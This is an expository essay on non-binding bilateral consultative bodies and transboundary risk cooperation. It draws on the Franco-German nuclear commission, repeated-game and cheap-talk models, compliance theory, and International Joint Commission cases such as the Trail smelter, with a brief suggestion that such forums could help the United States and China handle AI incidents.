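# Non-binding bilateral consultative bodies and cooperation on transboundary risks

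## What is a non-binding consultative body, and what does it do?

A non-binding consultative body is a standing forum in which two governments exchange information, investigate and advise, with no power to compel either government. Neighbouring states have long used such bodies to deal with transboundary risks, which are dangers that arise in one state and can harm another, such as a polluted river or a nuclear power station near a border. Rival states have tried similar arrangements for fishing, cyber theft and naval incidents. The United States and China have held talks on AI, and such a body is one way they might manage AI risks.

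The Franco-German commission on nuclear safety is a typical case. It met for the 52nd time on 1 and 2 July 2026, in Garching near Munich. According to *52nd meeting of the French-German commission on safety issues in nuclear installations* (2026), a notice from Germany's environment ministry (BMUKN), the German delegation included safety officials from the three federal states that border France, as well as staff of the federal nuclear waste office and of GRS, a technical safety organisation. The French delegates came from the national nuclear regulator. The two delegations discussed reactor safety, emergency planning, waste and radiation protection. The next meeting is due in France in 2027. France has a similar commission with Switzerland, which held its 35th plenary meeting a week before the Garching meeting, according to *Commission franco-suisse 2026* (2026) by the Swiss regulator ENSI.

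Two ministers founded the Franco-German commission in 1976 by an exchange of letters, according to *German-French Commission (DFK)*, a page on the German authorities' nuclear information portal. Both countries were building reactors in their border regions, and each needed to know what the other was doing. The commission regularly discusses Cattenom, a French plant with four reactors about 15 kilometres from Germany. In 2010 members of the German parliament asked what their government knew about incidents there, having counted nine for 2009 on the plant's website. In its reply, printed in Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenfälle im französischen Atomkraftwerk Cattenom* (2010), the government cited the French regulator's regular reports to the commission and gave a fuller count of nine events at level 1 of the international scale, which runs up to 7, and 36 at level 0.

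### Four features

A consultative body in this sense is bilateral. Two delegations can agree more easily than ten, but the format can exclude a third state with a stake in the issue. For example, the Irtysh rises in China and flows through Kazakhstan into Russia. According to Trombitcaia's (2009) report for the United Nations, *River Basin Commissions and Other Institutions for Transboundary Water Cooperation*, Kazakhstan tried to bring Russia into the talks about the river, but China insisted on keeping them bilateral.

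The body is also permanent and meets regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 24* draws on official guidance that describes river commissions as permanent bodies that meet reasonably regularly, with expert groups under them and often a secretariat.

The members of a non-binding consultative body share data, study problems and make recommendations. The body cannot order a government to follow its advice or penalize one that ignores it.

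A consultative body is non-binding if states have no legal duty to act on its recommendations, even when a binding treaty created it. The 1992 Water Convention, a UN agreement on shared rivers and lakes, obliges states that share a river to set up joint bodies. The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention requires states to consult about managing a shared river but does not require them to create a joint body. The German-Swiss nuclear commission is based on an agreement that has been in force since 1983 and applies in particular to plants within 20 kilometres of the border, according to *German-Swiss Commission (DSK)*. These three instruments create legal duties to consult, set up a body or share information, but none of them obliges states to follow a recommendation.

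Some bodies have powers beyond giving advice. The International Joint Commission between Canada and the United States rules on certain projects in boundary waters and also advises the two governments, according to its *Mission and Mandates*. Argentina and Uruguay gave their Salto Grande commission the job of creating a hydropower complex, which it now maintains. Only the advisory work of such bodies can show whether advice changes anything, because a builder who legally needs a permit has a different reason to comply.

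### Four tasks

Most of the work is routine information exchange. The event counts for Cattenom are one example, and another is France's October 2009 briefing to the commission on plans for more highly enriched fuel at the plant. River commissions exchange lists of pollution sources and planned waterworks.

Joint fact-finding goes further because experts from both sides investigate together and produce one shared set of findings. The Franco-German commission compared the safety of French and German plants, and a sister committee, set up by the two governments in 1990, applied the method to the design of future reactors. Frisch and Gros describe how this worked in *Status of the Harmonisation Process of the French and German Licensing Requirements*. Experts from one technical organisation in each country first spent about two years, in seven working groups, learning how the other country judged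 safety. They then drafted common positions. The two regulators' advisory groups debated the drafts in joint sessions and sent agreed recommendations to the committee, which adopted a first set in June 1993.

The method produced findings that were in neither country's rules. Older French and German plants had steam valves that could release roughly twice the steam flow produced at full power. The joint experts accepted that this margin came from conventional boiler rules rather than safety needs, and that oversized valves could even make some accidents worse. But they thought the valves might need to release 100% of the full-power flow, rather than the 75% the designer had proposed, and the designer raised the capacity to 100%. The experts' advice carried unusual weight because the designer wanted a reactor that both countries would license.

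Notification is a prompt message from one government to the other that a specified kind of event has happened or is planned. The commission's advice is not binding, but a January 1981 agreement requires France and Germany to tell each other about events that could have radiological effects across the border or might merely alarm people living near it. For the Cattenom plant, these messages travel through a dedicated system, set up by the French side, that links the operator with the emergency authorities in France, Germany and Luxembourg.

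Consultation after an incident is slower and more thorough. After an incident on 9 April 2014 at reactor 1 of Fessenheim, another French plant near the German border, the French regulator, ASN, published a notice on 17 April. According to its *Incident of 9 April 2014 on reactor 1 of the Fessenheim NPP*, it then presented the event to the members of the Franco-German commission on 22 May and again on 16 September. A six-week wait would be far too long for an alarm, but it is reasonable for working out what went wrong and letting the neighbour ask about it.

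### Courts, inspectorates, hotlines and unofficial talks

A consultative body can take up a problem long before anyone has a legal claim, but it cannot decide a dispute between two parties with a binding ruling, as a court can.

A consultative body usually works with the information each side chooses to provide. An inspectorate, by contrast, has the right to enter sites, take samples and read records, so it can check what a state says about its conduct against evidence that the state does not control. In a later reply to parliament, also published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German government answered questions about cross-connections between safety systems in French plants near the border by saying that the French regulator was responsible for assessing them.

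Hotlines are used almost entirely for urgent messages, not for work such as comparing ten years of measurements. Diplomats count them among confidence-building measures, which are steps, usually voluntary, that lower the chance of a misunderstanding between rivals. A consultative forum can serve the same purpose, and the two often operate side by side.

A consultative body is part of Track One diplomacy, meaning official talks between governments, even when outside experts take part, as they do on the German side of the Franco-German commission. Track Two diplomacy consists of unofficial talks between experts or former officials, who can try out ideas without committing anyone. Members of a consultative body can take a finding directly to the ministry that would have to act on it, but this connection to government also makes them speak less freely than Track Two participants.

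### The direction of harm, and what the other side can see

When a river carries pollution from an upstream state to a downstream one, the upstream state has little of its own to gain from restraint. Trombitcaia notes that Turkey has faced serious criticism for large water diversions it undertook without consulting Iraq and Syria. Having a forum does not give the downstream state anything to bargain with. China and Kazakhstan have a joint commission, but it approaches China's diversions on the Irtysh and the Ili "with extreme caution".

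When two states can each harm the other, both gain if both take care. This applies to countries with reactors along a common border, as France and Germany had when they set up their commission. Germany shut its last power reactors in 2023, so the danger from power plants now runs mainly from France to Germany. The annual meetings have continued, which proves only that they require little enough of the two states to survive the change, but suggests that a body can outlast the balance of interests that produced it.

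Cattenom also shows what a state exposed to one-way harm can achieve by other means. The operator applied to raise the plant's permitted discharge of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into the Moselle to 200 terabecquerels a year. The French authorities refused and lowered the limit to 140. The German government attributed this to objections that German authorities and citizens had made during the French licensing procedure. European law required the French authorities to hear these objections, so the result is weak evidence about the commission itself.

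How much the other side can observe also matters. German state agencies measure radioactivity around Cattenom themselves, so a substantial release would show up in data that France does not control. The wiring and pipework inside the plant are closer to hidden conduct, meaning behaviour that the other side cannot observe directly, or observes only late and with error. A forum may therefore deal well with the visible part of a danger while learning little about the hidden part. In *Information and International Agreements*, a study of nearly 200 treaties, Raustiala (2010) writes that a lack of information about how states perform is often a major barrier to cooperation.

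### Why governments choose weak arrangements

Governments sometimes write binding rules and send inspectors. Legal scholars call an arrangement soft when its obligations are weak, its terms are vague or it gives little authority to a third party. A consultative body is soft in at least the last sense, even if a formal treaty underlies it. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives the classic explanation of why states settle for less than a treaty. Informal agreements let governments avoid formal, visible pledges and the political obstacles of ratification. They are also quick to make, can be kept quiet, and leave room to change or abandon the bargain later.

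The delays Lipson had in mind can last for years. The test ban treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete. SALT II, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear arms, took seven, and the US Senate never ratified it. When the United States and the European Community clashed over mergers and antitrust, they gave up the idea of a special treaty because Congress and the member states would have had to approve it. Instead, they discussed regular meetings, better exchange of information and talks on current cases, an arrangement close to a consultative body.

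Soft arrangements also require a government to give up less sovereignty. They suit problems that nobody yet understands well, because the parties can learn about the danger before they set rules for it.

Vabulas (2011) argues that informal intergovernmental organisations, which lack a formal treaty, a permanent secretariat or both, matter in their own right and not only as stepping stones to formal ones. However, a weak body is not always a considered response to a problem. Verdier, in *The dilemma of informal governance*, distinguishes explanations based on efficiency from those based on power, and Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, gives power a large role in explaining how these bodies emerge. Governments may disagree about how formal a body should be, and the stronger one may get its way. Domestic opposition can make a formal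 body impossible. Negotiators who face few constraints at home may prefer an informal body because it preserves their freedom to act. A forum without powers may therefore be the most that the less willing government would accept.

The main objection is that states can easily drop soft commitments. Guzman calls it puzzling that states often choose soft law or leave out monitoring and dispute resolution. International law offers few ways to enforce a promise, so states ought to want their promises to be as credible as possible. Lipson gives the example of the Bretton Woods monetary system, which in its last years depended on a tacit agreement among European central banks not to exchange their dollars for gold. Germany and France abandoned the agreement, and the system collapsed.

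Formal treaties offer less protection than the objection implies. Iraq later declared its 1975 border agreement with Iran "null and void", although the text called the frontiers permanent. Treaties can also omit the penalties one would expect, and *What's left out and why?* examines whether states then handle punishment informally. The gold case also partly supports consultation. Germany and France reneged because they believed that the United States had already broken its own tacit promise to restrain inflation. A consultative body exists to inform such beliefs about the other side's conduct, though better information might only have confirmed this one.

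Governments in a non-binding consultative body promise little beyond meeting and talking, so they have few promises to break. But a government can become less candid without anyone noticing for a while, because it can keep attending while reporting less.

### Does it work, when, and could it work for AI?

It is hard to tell whether such bodies change what governments do. A commission can meet amicably for fifty years while both governments act just as they would have without it. Governments may also send a forum only the problems they already expect to solve, and this selection effect would make the forum look more effective than it is.

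If some consultative bodies do make a difference, their effect may depend on the direction of harm, how visible each country's conduct is, money, staff, and relations between the two governments.

A forum of this kind might help the United States and China deal with AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. An incident could begin in either country and reach the other, so both have a reason to talk. But much of the relevant conduct takes place inside companies and government agencies, where the other country has nothing like a measuring station on the Moselle to monitor it.

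## How can talking change conduct when the forum cannot punish anyone?

The two governments can punish each other. If one of them pollutes a shared lake or hides an accident, the other can drop its own precautions, stop sharing data or withhold help on an unrelated matter. The forum takes no part in that decision, but it can improve the information they act on. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suspect that the most effective enforcement between states is decentralised in this way. Their examples include the linking of issues in US-Soviet relations during the Kissinger years. In their view, a penalty need not be fair or proportionate, as long as the cheater loses at least as much as it gained by cheating.

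### A shared alarm

Suppose two states have factories on the same lake. Each year, each government either restrains its factories or cheats by letting them dump waste. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and its neighbour gets 0. In any single year, a government does better by cheating whatever its neighbour does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. But a government that cheats one year may lose its neighbour's restraint in later years.

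Neither government can see inside the other's factories, but both can hear an alarm on the lake. The alarm sounds with probability d if someone has cheated, and with probability e if nobody has, perhaps because a storm stirred up old sediment. Once it sounds, both governments cheat permanently.

Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government puts on the next year relative to this one. While cooperation lasts, each year brings a government 2 more than it would get after a collapse. Write S for the total value of these extra payoffs, with later years counted at their reduced weight. The government gets 2 now, and if the alarm stays silent it faces the same prospect again next year:

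S = 2 + w(1 − e)S, so S = 2 / (1 − w(1 − e))

Cheating brings 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. It also raises the chance of an alarm from e to d, and an alarm wipes out everything that S would have been worth from next year on. The expected loss is w(d − e)S. Restraint holds only if this loss is at least as large as the gain:

w(d − e)S ≥ 2, which simplifies to w ≥ 1 / (1 + d − 2e)

With a perfect alarm (d = 1, e = 0), the two governments can sustain restraint if w is at least 0.5. With a poor alarm, for example d = 0.4 and e = 0.2, the required weight is 1. A government would have to care about every future year as much as this one, so in practice restraint fails. With a better alarm (d = 0.8, e = 0.05), the required weight falls to about 0.59.

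In this formula, lowering the false-alarm rate e has the same effect as raising d by twice as much. Starting from the poor alarm, cutting e from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the required weight to about 0.83, as does raising d from 0.4 to 0.6. False alarms matter more because they make cheating harder to tell from bad luck and also shorten the cooperation that a cheater stands to lose. Even at e = 0.05, cooperation between two governments that never cheat ends after 20 years on average.

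So a consultative body might help largely by explaining innocent events, as the French regulator did when it took the 2014 Fessenheim incident to the Franco-German commission. Prompt notification and joint fact-finding can both lower e, and joint fact-finding can also raise d if the experts get to see enough. Real governments seldom end cooperation permanently over one bad reading. A shorter penalty would make false alarms less harmful, but would also deter less.

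The example assumes that each government has something to withdraw and is willing to withdraw it. A downstream state on a one-way river may have nothing to withdraw, unless it can link the river to another issue. A government that does have something to withdraw may be unwilling to do so. Between the world wars, Japan broke the limits of the Washington naval treaty, partly in secret. Downs and colleagues, drawing on Robert Kaufman's historical work, report that the United States missed most of the violations, and that domestic politics limited its response to those that officials knew of or suspected.

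### When each side sees something different

Governments rarely have one alarm that both trust. More often each has its own instruments and informants, and the two sets of evidence disagree.

Economists have studied this problem mainly in cartels, where cooperation harms everyone else but the logic is the same. A member that secretly cuts its price takes customers from its rivals. The rivals cannot see the cut, only their own sales, which also change for other reasons. In Kandori and Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998), each firm therefore receives a different and imperfect signal. A firm with poor sales may suspect cheating while another sees nothing wrong. If the suspicious firm retaliates, the other may take this for an unprovoked attack. The paper shows that firms can clear up this confusion by telling one another what they have observed, and that they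 can have good reason to do so voluntarily.

An example in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) shows how talk can help even though a cheater can also lie. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. Each player then privately receives a "high" or "low" signal. Both signals are equally likely whatever the players do, so a player learns nothing about the other's conduct from its own signal alone. But the players' signals nearly always match if both cooperate, and match only half the time if either cheats.

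Without communication, cooperation is impossible because nobody can detect cheating. This changes if the players announce their signals after each round and cooperate only as long as all past announcements have matched. A cheater then faces an even chance of a mismatch whatever it announces. A cooperator gains nothing by lying, since a false report can only make a mismatch more likely. Cooperation holds if the players put enough weight on the future (above one half in this example) and mismatches between cooperators are rare enough. With a weight of 0.9 and a 2% chance of an accidental mismatch, each player averages about 1.7 a round, compared with 0 without communication.

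Awaya and Krishna give a natural reason why signals might behave this way. If both players are investigating the same fact, and careful work yields a fairly accurate answer while careless work yields a random one, two careful players will usually agree. Likewise, persistent disagreement between two national teams sampling the same lake suggests that at least one of them is not doing the job honestly.

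The result depends on the pattern of the signals. In a second example, Awaya and Krishna reverse this pattern, so that the players' signals match closely only when both cheat. A cheater can then announce a signal at random and look exactly like a cooperator, so talk cannot sustain cooperation. Exchanging reports therefore helps two governments only if honest conduct produces evidence that both can compare.

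In *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), Awaya and Krishna studied two price-setting firms that see neither each other's prices nor each other's sales. Under certain conditions, the firms could come close to perfect collusion only if they could talk. This result holds for a fixed level of patience. Awaya and Krishna acknowledge a theorem by Sugaya showing that, in very general settings, sufficiently patient players can cooperate without communicating. Talk therefore matters most for governments that are patient, but not extremely so, which probably describes most of them.

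In *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Compte (1998) points out that a player may keep quiet about a bad signal because the resulting sanction would hurt the accuser too. This is a particular weakness of a bilateral forum, where each side depends on the other's candour. With three or more players, the group may be able to detect cheating without everyone's report. Compte's result is weaker for two players, though he still finds that they can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. Players can also deter cheating with less loss if they hold back their observations and release them in batches. This gives some support to periodic reviews, but it doesn't help in an emergency, which needs a message the same day.

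A go-between can also help. *The Power of Communication* (Rahman 2014) finds that a trade association could sustain collusion by mediating what firms tell each other, even in a market where earlier theorists had thought collusion impossible. A joint secretariat could in principle sustain cooperation between two governments in a similar way.

Experiments suggest that the timing and content of talk matter. In common-resource games studied by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, and cited by Awaya and Krishna, participants who could talk during repeated play cooperated more than those who could talk only beforehand. This is a point in favour of standing forums over one-off summits. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, found that credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages in their laboratory game, though promises to cooperate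 also helped. Delegates who only exchange assurances may therefore omit the most useful message, which is how their governments would respond to cheating.

### What unverifiable talk can convey

Two teams can compare water samples, but when only one government knows how bad its accident was, the other has nothing to check the report against. Economists call such a message cheap talk because the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it.

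Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when interests differ. In their model, the informed party reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the ranges can be finer when the two parties have more similar interests.

For example, suppose an accident's severity is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The neighbour wants its response to match the severity, while the government that had the accident wants a response weaker by 0.1. If the neighbour believed exact figures, the reporting government would understate every figure, and the neighbour would soon stop believing them. But a report limited to two words can still be credible. The government says "minor" if severity is below 0.7 and "serious" if it is above. The neighbour responds at the middle of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a severity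 of exactly 0.7, the reporting government would like a response of 0.6, midway between those two, so it has no reason to move the line. If the gap in preferences grows from 0.1 to 0.25, the line reaches 1, the government calls every accident "minor", and the neighbour learns nothing from the word.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full disclosure is possible when two sides want the same outcome, but talk achieves nothing when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Neighbours with a dangerous plant between them fall somewhere in the middle, because both want to prevent a disaster but disagree about blame and cost. Their reports may be honest and still leave out a good deal.

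Governments have less room to lie when they share evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the information is verifiable, so that a party can withhold it but cannot lie. Raw data that both sides can check come close to this case. A reluctant government can still withhold data, but its neighbour can at least notice what is missing.

### Explanations that need no threat

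Some scholars of international institutions put less weight on retaliation. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments often miss deals that would benefit both sides because it takes so much work to learn what the other side wants, agree on terms and watch how the deal works out. A standing institution makes this work easier each time. The French and German reactor experts had to learn each other's methods only once, and could then use that knowledge for every later question. Regular dealing also gives each government a reputation to protect. According to Downs and Jones, reputation became central to the leading theory of how states cooperate without a central authority.

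Peter Haas emphasised the role of experts. In 1992 he popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share an understanding of what causes a problem and what would help. Ministers who face an unfamiliar danger turn to these specialists and may come to see their own interests differently. On this view, a forum can change policy without threats, because a government that learns, for example, that its own lakes are dying may act for its own sake.

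In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that deliberate violation of agreements is uncommon. A state may fall short because the text is ambiguous, because it lacks the means to do what it promised, or because the change takes time. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30%, for example, must change what power companies and drivers do, which requires laws, regulators and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully met its reporting requirement. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

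If this is right, consultation is close to the proper remedy, since delegates can clear up a misunderstanding or find out who needs help. Chayes and Chayes apply the argument even to the Cold War. The United States accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations every year, and they judged every charge open to dispute except the one about a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty on missile defences required such radars to be on the edge of the country. The Soviet Union had already built others as much as 400 kilometres inside the border, and the United States had not reacted. Some observers thought this lack of reaction contributed to the decision to build at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres inside.

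The Americans also had a grey area. In the 1980s, a legal unit in the Pentagon checked each test for a planned space-based missile defence against detailed rules meant to keep it within the treaty. But the rules were secret, and they relied on design limits that outsiders could not necessarily see. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Even a government that sincerely restrains itself may be unable to show others that it is doing so.

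Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states in general keep their promises. They treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption that is useful to people who want to improve compliance. The assumption is reasonable for designing a treaty, but it is not evidence that consultation works.

### Easy promises

Downs and colleagues call this the managerial school, and their reply is an important warning for anyone studying consultative bodies. A high rate of compliance, they argue, may mean only that states promised what they were going to do anyway. They compare judging agreements by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music, and states choose their agreements in much the same way.

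They argue that what matters is an agreement's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade deal, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the deal gets deeper. Suppose two states start with tariffs of 100% and value the next period's payoffs at 0.95 times the current period's. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

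Their historical examples are mixed but mostly support their argument. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Negotiators reached agreement on the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution programme that many scholars credited to an epistemic community, by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution got worse.

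Oil tankers provide a more useful comparison. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. It then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect although the tanks were expensive. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks. Port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day. Members of the managerial school treat this as a success for transparency. Downs and colleagues answer that the penalty was just as necessary, and they seem right. In the terms of the lake example, the new rule brought d close to 1 and e close to 0, and it also gave owners a financial reason to comply.

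They concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They set this aside because nobody knows how to produce such changes on purpose. But Haas's experts are supposed to supply ideas, so the concession leaves room for a forum without powers to have some effect.

Later evidence from air pollution does not fully support either school. In *Can the management school explain noncompliance with international environmental agreements?*, Tveit tested Chayes and Chayes's three explanations for noncompliance on the Gothenburg Protocol, a 1999 agreement on emissions in Europe. The text was clear and the parties had enough time. States with more political capacity did not comply more, and unexpected events explained only a small part of the failures. Norway, a rich country and an early leader on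 air pollution, badly missed its 2010 target for nitrogen oxides. In *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?*, Tveit (2018) found that Norwegian policy did not fit the enforcement school either, since Norway imposed a tax on these emissions in 2007, too late to meet the deadline. In a doctoral thesis, Tveit also found that a series of European Union directives had cut emissions considerably. The EU offers governments help and can take action against them, so this result fits a combination of the two theories.

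### What the cases can test

These explanations lead to different expectations about where a consultative body will make a difference.

| If this is what matters | Then the cases should show | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better information for governments that can retaliate | Restraint where each side can hurt the other and the forum helps them tell cheating from accident | Restraint by a state whose neighbour has no leverage |
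| Aligned interests | Precise reports on common dangers, vague ones where blame or advantage is at stake | Candid reports that hurt the sender and that nobody could have checked |
| Lower costs of dealing | Quicker agreements, and more of them, once the forum exists | An old forum whose members still bargain from scratch |
| Shared expert understanding | Policy that changes soon after the experts agree, even if harm runs one way | Experts who agree for years while policy stays the same |
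| Capacity and ambiguity | Failures where terms are unclear or agencies are weak, which money and clarification can cure | Well-funded governments that miss clear targets |
| Shallow commitments | Governments that follow cheap advice and ignore costly advice unless refusal would cost them something | Costly changes with no penalty in prospect |

When both governments accept advice that is easy to follow, nearly every explanation in the table could account for it. Such cases may make up much of the record, because governments choose which problems to refer to a forum. A better test is advice that would burden a government that could refuse it without retaliation. If that government follows the advice, fear of retaliation cannot explain why, but expert persuasion might.

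To judge whether a forum changed a government's conduct, we have to estimate what the government would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines for a treaty: conditions when governments signed it, and the trend in the years before. Both also work for a commission's recommendation, although a trend can change for reasons unrelated to the advice, such as a new government or cheaper technology.

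## What has the International Joint Commission's advice achieved?

Canada and the United States set up the International Joint Commission under the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909, and it has advised them on their shared waters for more than a century. Its record should therefore include some advice that was costly to follow and that a government was free to ignore. Each country appoints three commissioners, who are supposed to pursue the common interest of both countries. At least four of the six must sign a decision, so neither country's commissioners can make one alone.

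Pentland and Yuzyk describe two main functions of the commission in *The International Joint Commission*. It approves dams and other works that would change water levels or flows across the border and sets the conditions for running them, and these rulings are binding. It also investigates questions that the governments send it, called references, and makes non-binding recommendations. The commission cannot open an inquiry itself. The treaty lets either government make a reference alone, but by tradition both send the same text.

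For a large reference, the commission appoints a board of experts from both countries. They serve in a "personal and professional" capacity, not as delegates of their employers. They can question the other country's data or ask for new measurements. The board reports to the commissioners, who advise both governments.

Shortly before the treaty's centenary, Dennis Schornack, a former chair of the US section, and his adviser John Nevin counted the commission's cases. By their count in *The International Joint Commission*, it had received 57 references and 61 applications for approval, 49 of which it granted. The treaty also allows the two governments to ask for a binding decision on a dispute, but they had never done so.

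### The Trail smelter

The best-known reference concerned a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border. The Columbia valley funnels the smelter's fumes south into Washington State. Between 1916 and 1926 its sulphur dioxide emissions doubled to about 20,000 tons a month, and American farmers complained of damaged crops. Temby and Munton report in *The International Joint Commission and Air Pollution* that the company investigated the complaints, found some merit in them and offered compensation. Some farmers accepted. Others organised, refused the money and gained politicians' attention, and the US government pressed Canada for a reference.

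Canada agreed in 1928. The governments asked the commission how much damage the fumes had done, what compensation would be fair and what effect the smelter would have in future. They did not ask how to reduce the emissions, though they left the commission free to comment on other problems the fumes caused.

The commission had a small staff and no expertise in air pollution, so Canada's National Research Council lent it scientists. They measured sulphur dioxide from the ground and from aircraft, compared tree rings inside and outside the affected area, analysed conifer needles for signs of past exposure to the fumes, and grew plants in controlled doses of the gas. All the experts whom Temby and Munton name were Canadian, so the fieldwork may have been less collaborative than the hearings, which the commissioners held on both sides of the border. The Canadian scientists disputed some American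 claims but agreed that the smelter was significantly harming farms and trees in Washington, a finding their own government could hardly dismiss as foreign propaganda.

In February 1931 the commission found the smelter at fault and recommended $350,000 for damage through the end of that year. The farmers had demanded $750,000 and the company preferred to pay little or nothing, so the sum was close to the midpoint. Temby and Munton consider the sum more a political compromise than a scientific result. The commissioners also recommended that the company finish the pollution controls it had begun or planned.

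The United States, the injured side, rejected the sum. Some senior State Department officials favoured the report, but Washington State and its allies in Congress opposed the amount. Fresh fumes in 1933 and 1934 revived the protests, and President Franklin D. Roosevelt intervened. In a 1935 convention with the United States, Canada agreed to pay $350,000, the amount the commission had recommended four years earlier. The convention also created a tribunal of three jurists to rule on damage after 1931. The tribunal had no power to reopen the original sum and added only $78,000 for 1932 to 1937, though legal scholars usually credit it with settling the case.

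The commission's figure therefore lasted, though the United States accepted it only as part of a bargain that included a binding tribunal. The commission's effect on the smoke is less clear. Emissions fell by two-thirds from 1930 to 1932, after the company opened three sulphuric acid plants in 1931. Since the commissioners had endorsed controls that the company was already building or planning, their recommendation cannot explain much of the fall. The inquiry itself might, because the company knew from 1928 it could face a large bill. Profit also helped, since the company turned captured sulphur into fertiliser, which later brought in more than its zinc did. The Depression may also have reduced emissions by reducing output.

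Emissions rose again from 1933 to 1935, while the commission's advice remained unaccepted. They fell again after the company installed more equipment in 1936 and 1937, when the tribunal was already at work. In 1938 the tribunal capped emissions in the growing season at 100 tons a day. Advice, money and the prospect of a binding order all encouraged lower emissions at Trail, and it is hard to separate their effects clearly.

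### Dirty air at Detroit and Sarnia

The wind carries smoke from Detroit's steelworks and power plants across the Detroit River into Windsor, Ontario. In 1949, after 15 years of Canadian complaints, the two governments referred the problem to the Commission, but asked only about smoke from steam freighters on the river. The commissioners objected in 1952 that this drew attention away from the main sources. The governments did not widen the question at the time, so the final report in 1960 could recommend limits only for the ships, whose owners were already switching from coal to oil.

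A second reference, in 1966, covered both the factories and Sarnia, an Ontario city whose petrochemical complex was annoying its American neighbours in Port Huron. Temby and Munton think this was probably a compromise, since suspected polluters in both countries were now under investigation.

Until then the companies had controlled the information about Sarnia's air. Their research committee paid for the monitoring, owned the results and did not measure what individual plants emitted. Ontario's health department saw the data every month but could not share them with the public. The commission's inquiry ended this control. In 1972 the commission reported that the Detroit area produced about ten times as much sulphur dioxide and particulate matter as the Windsor area, and that Detroit's pollution was crossing the border. Sarnia's pollution affected Port Huron less than Port Huron's mayor believed.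 The wind there blows mostly along the river, so the pollution mainly harmed Sarnia's own residents.

The commission recommended common air quality objectives and a joint board to coordinate the work. Michigan and Ontario set up a committee in 1973 and promised in 1974 to meet the objectives by the end of 1978. Particulate emissions in the two border areas fell from more than 950,000 tons in 1971 to less than 440,000 in 1975. Temby and Munton cannot separate the commission's influence from that of the US Clean Air Act of 1970, Ontario's takeover of air regulation from its cities in 1967, and a run of hostile press coverage.

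Particulate levels stopped improving after 1975, and Michigan and Ontario missed their deadline. The air improved again in the early 1980s, when many old factories closed in a recession. The commission declared its monitoring board's work done and disbanded the board in January 1984. The inquiry gave both governments far better data than other polluted regions had and corrected a mistaken belief about who was harming whom, but the agreed targets were much less effective.

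### The Great Lakes

For the commission's first study of pollution in the Great Lakes, investigators took nearly 18,000 samples along the border in 1913 and 1914. They found water in several lakes and rivers so full of bacteria that even treatment would not make it fit to drink. In 1920, at the governments' request, the commission drafted a treaty that would have let it regulate sewage on both sides of the border, but the governments never signed it.

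The two governments sent the commission another reference in 1964, this one on the lower lakes. The commission called for urgent action, common water quality objectives and a watchdog role for itself. This time the governments agreed, and President Nixon and Prime Minister Trudeau signed the Great Lakes Water Quality Agreement in 1972. Both countries then worked to stop direct discharges and reduce the excess nutrients that feed algae. Water quality improved substantially in the 1970s and 1980s, though progress later slowed.

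The commission had good data on both occasions, so evidence alone did not produce the second result. The 1920 draft would have required governments to hand over domestic authority, while the later report's proposals were much less demanding. The later report also came at the height of the environmental movement, and the agreement coincided with the US Clean Water Act. Schornack and Nevin attribute the commission's successes largely to timing. The advice probably gave the two governments a common plan when voters wanted one, but the governments might well have cleaned up their own shores anyway.

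Clamen and Macfarlane, in *The First Century of the International Joint Commission*, call the Great Lakes agreements arguably the commission's greatest success, but find it difficult to say how well they have worked. The governments have not spent what the task requires, and many of the original problems seem to be returning. The governments replaced the 1972 agreement with a new one in 1978, which they have since updated several times. The commission now assesses their progress every three years, according to its *Share Your Perspectives on Canada, US Great Lakes Water Quality Progress* (2026).

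### A record without a tally

Schornack and Nevin found only two cases, in some 118 applications and references, in which the commissioners divided along national lines and sent separate reports. Both concerned neighbouring rivers in the dry country between Montana and Alberta. In one, a 1948 reference on the Waterton and Belly rivers, Alberta wanted to use the entire flow, while Montana used none of it. American engineers studied a tunnel through a mountain to capture a share and found it infeasible, so the United States asked Canada to give up water from another river. The commissioners could not agree, and after further consultations Alberta went on with its irrigation works.

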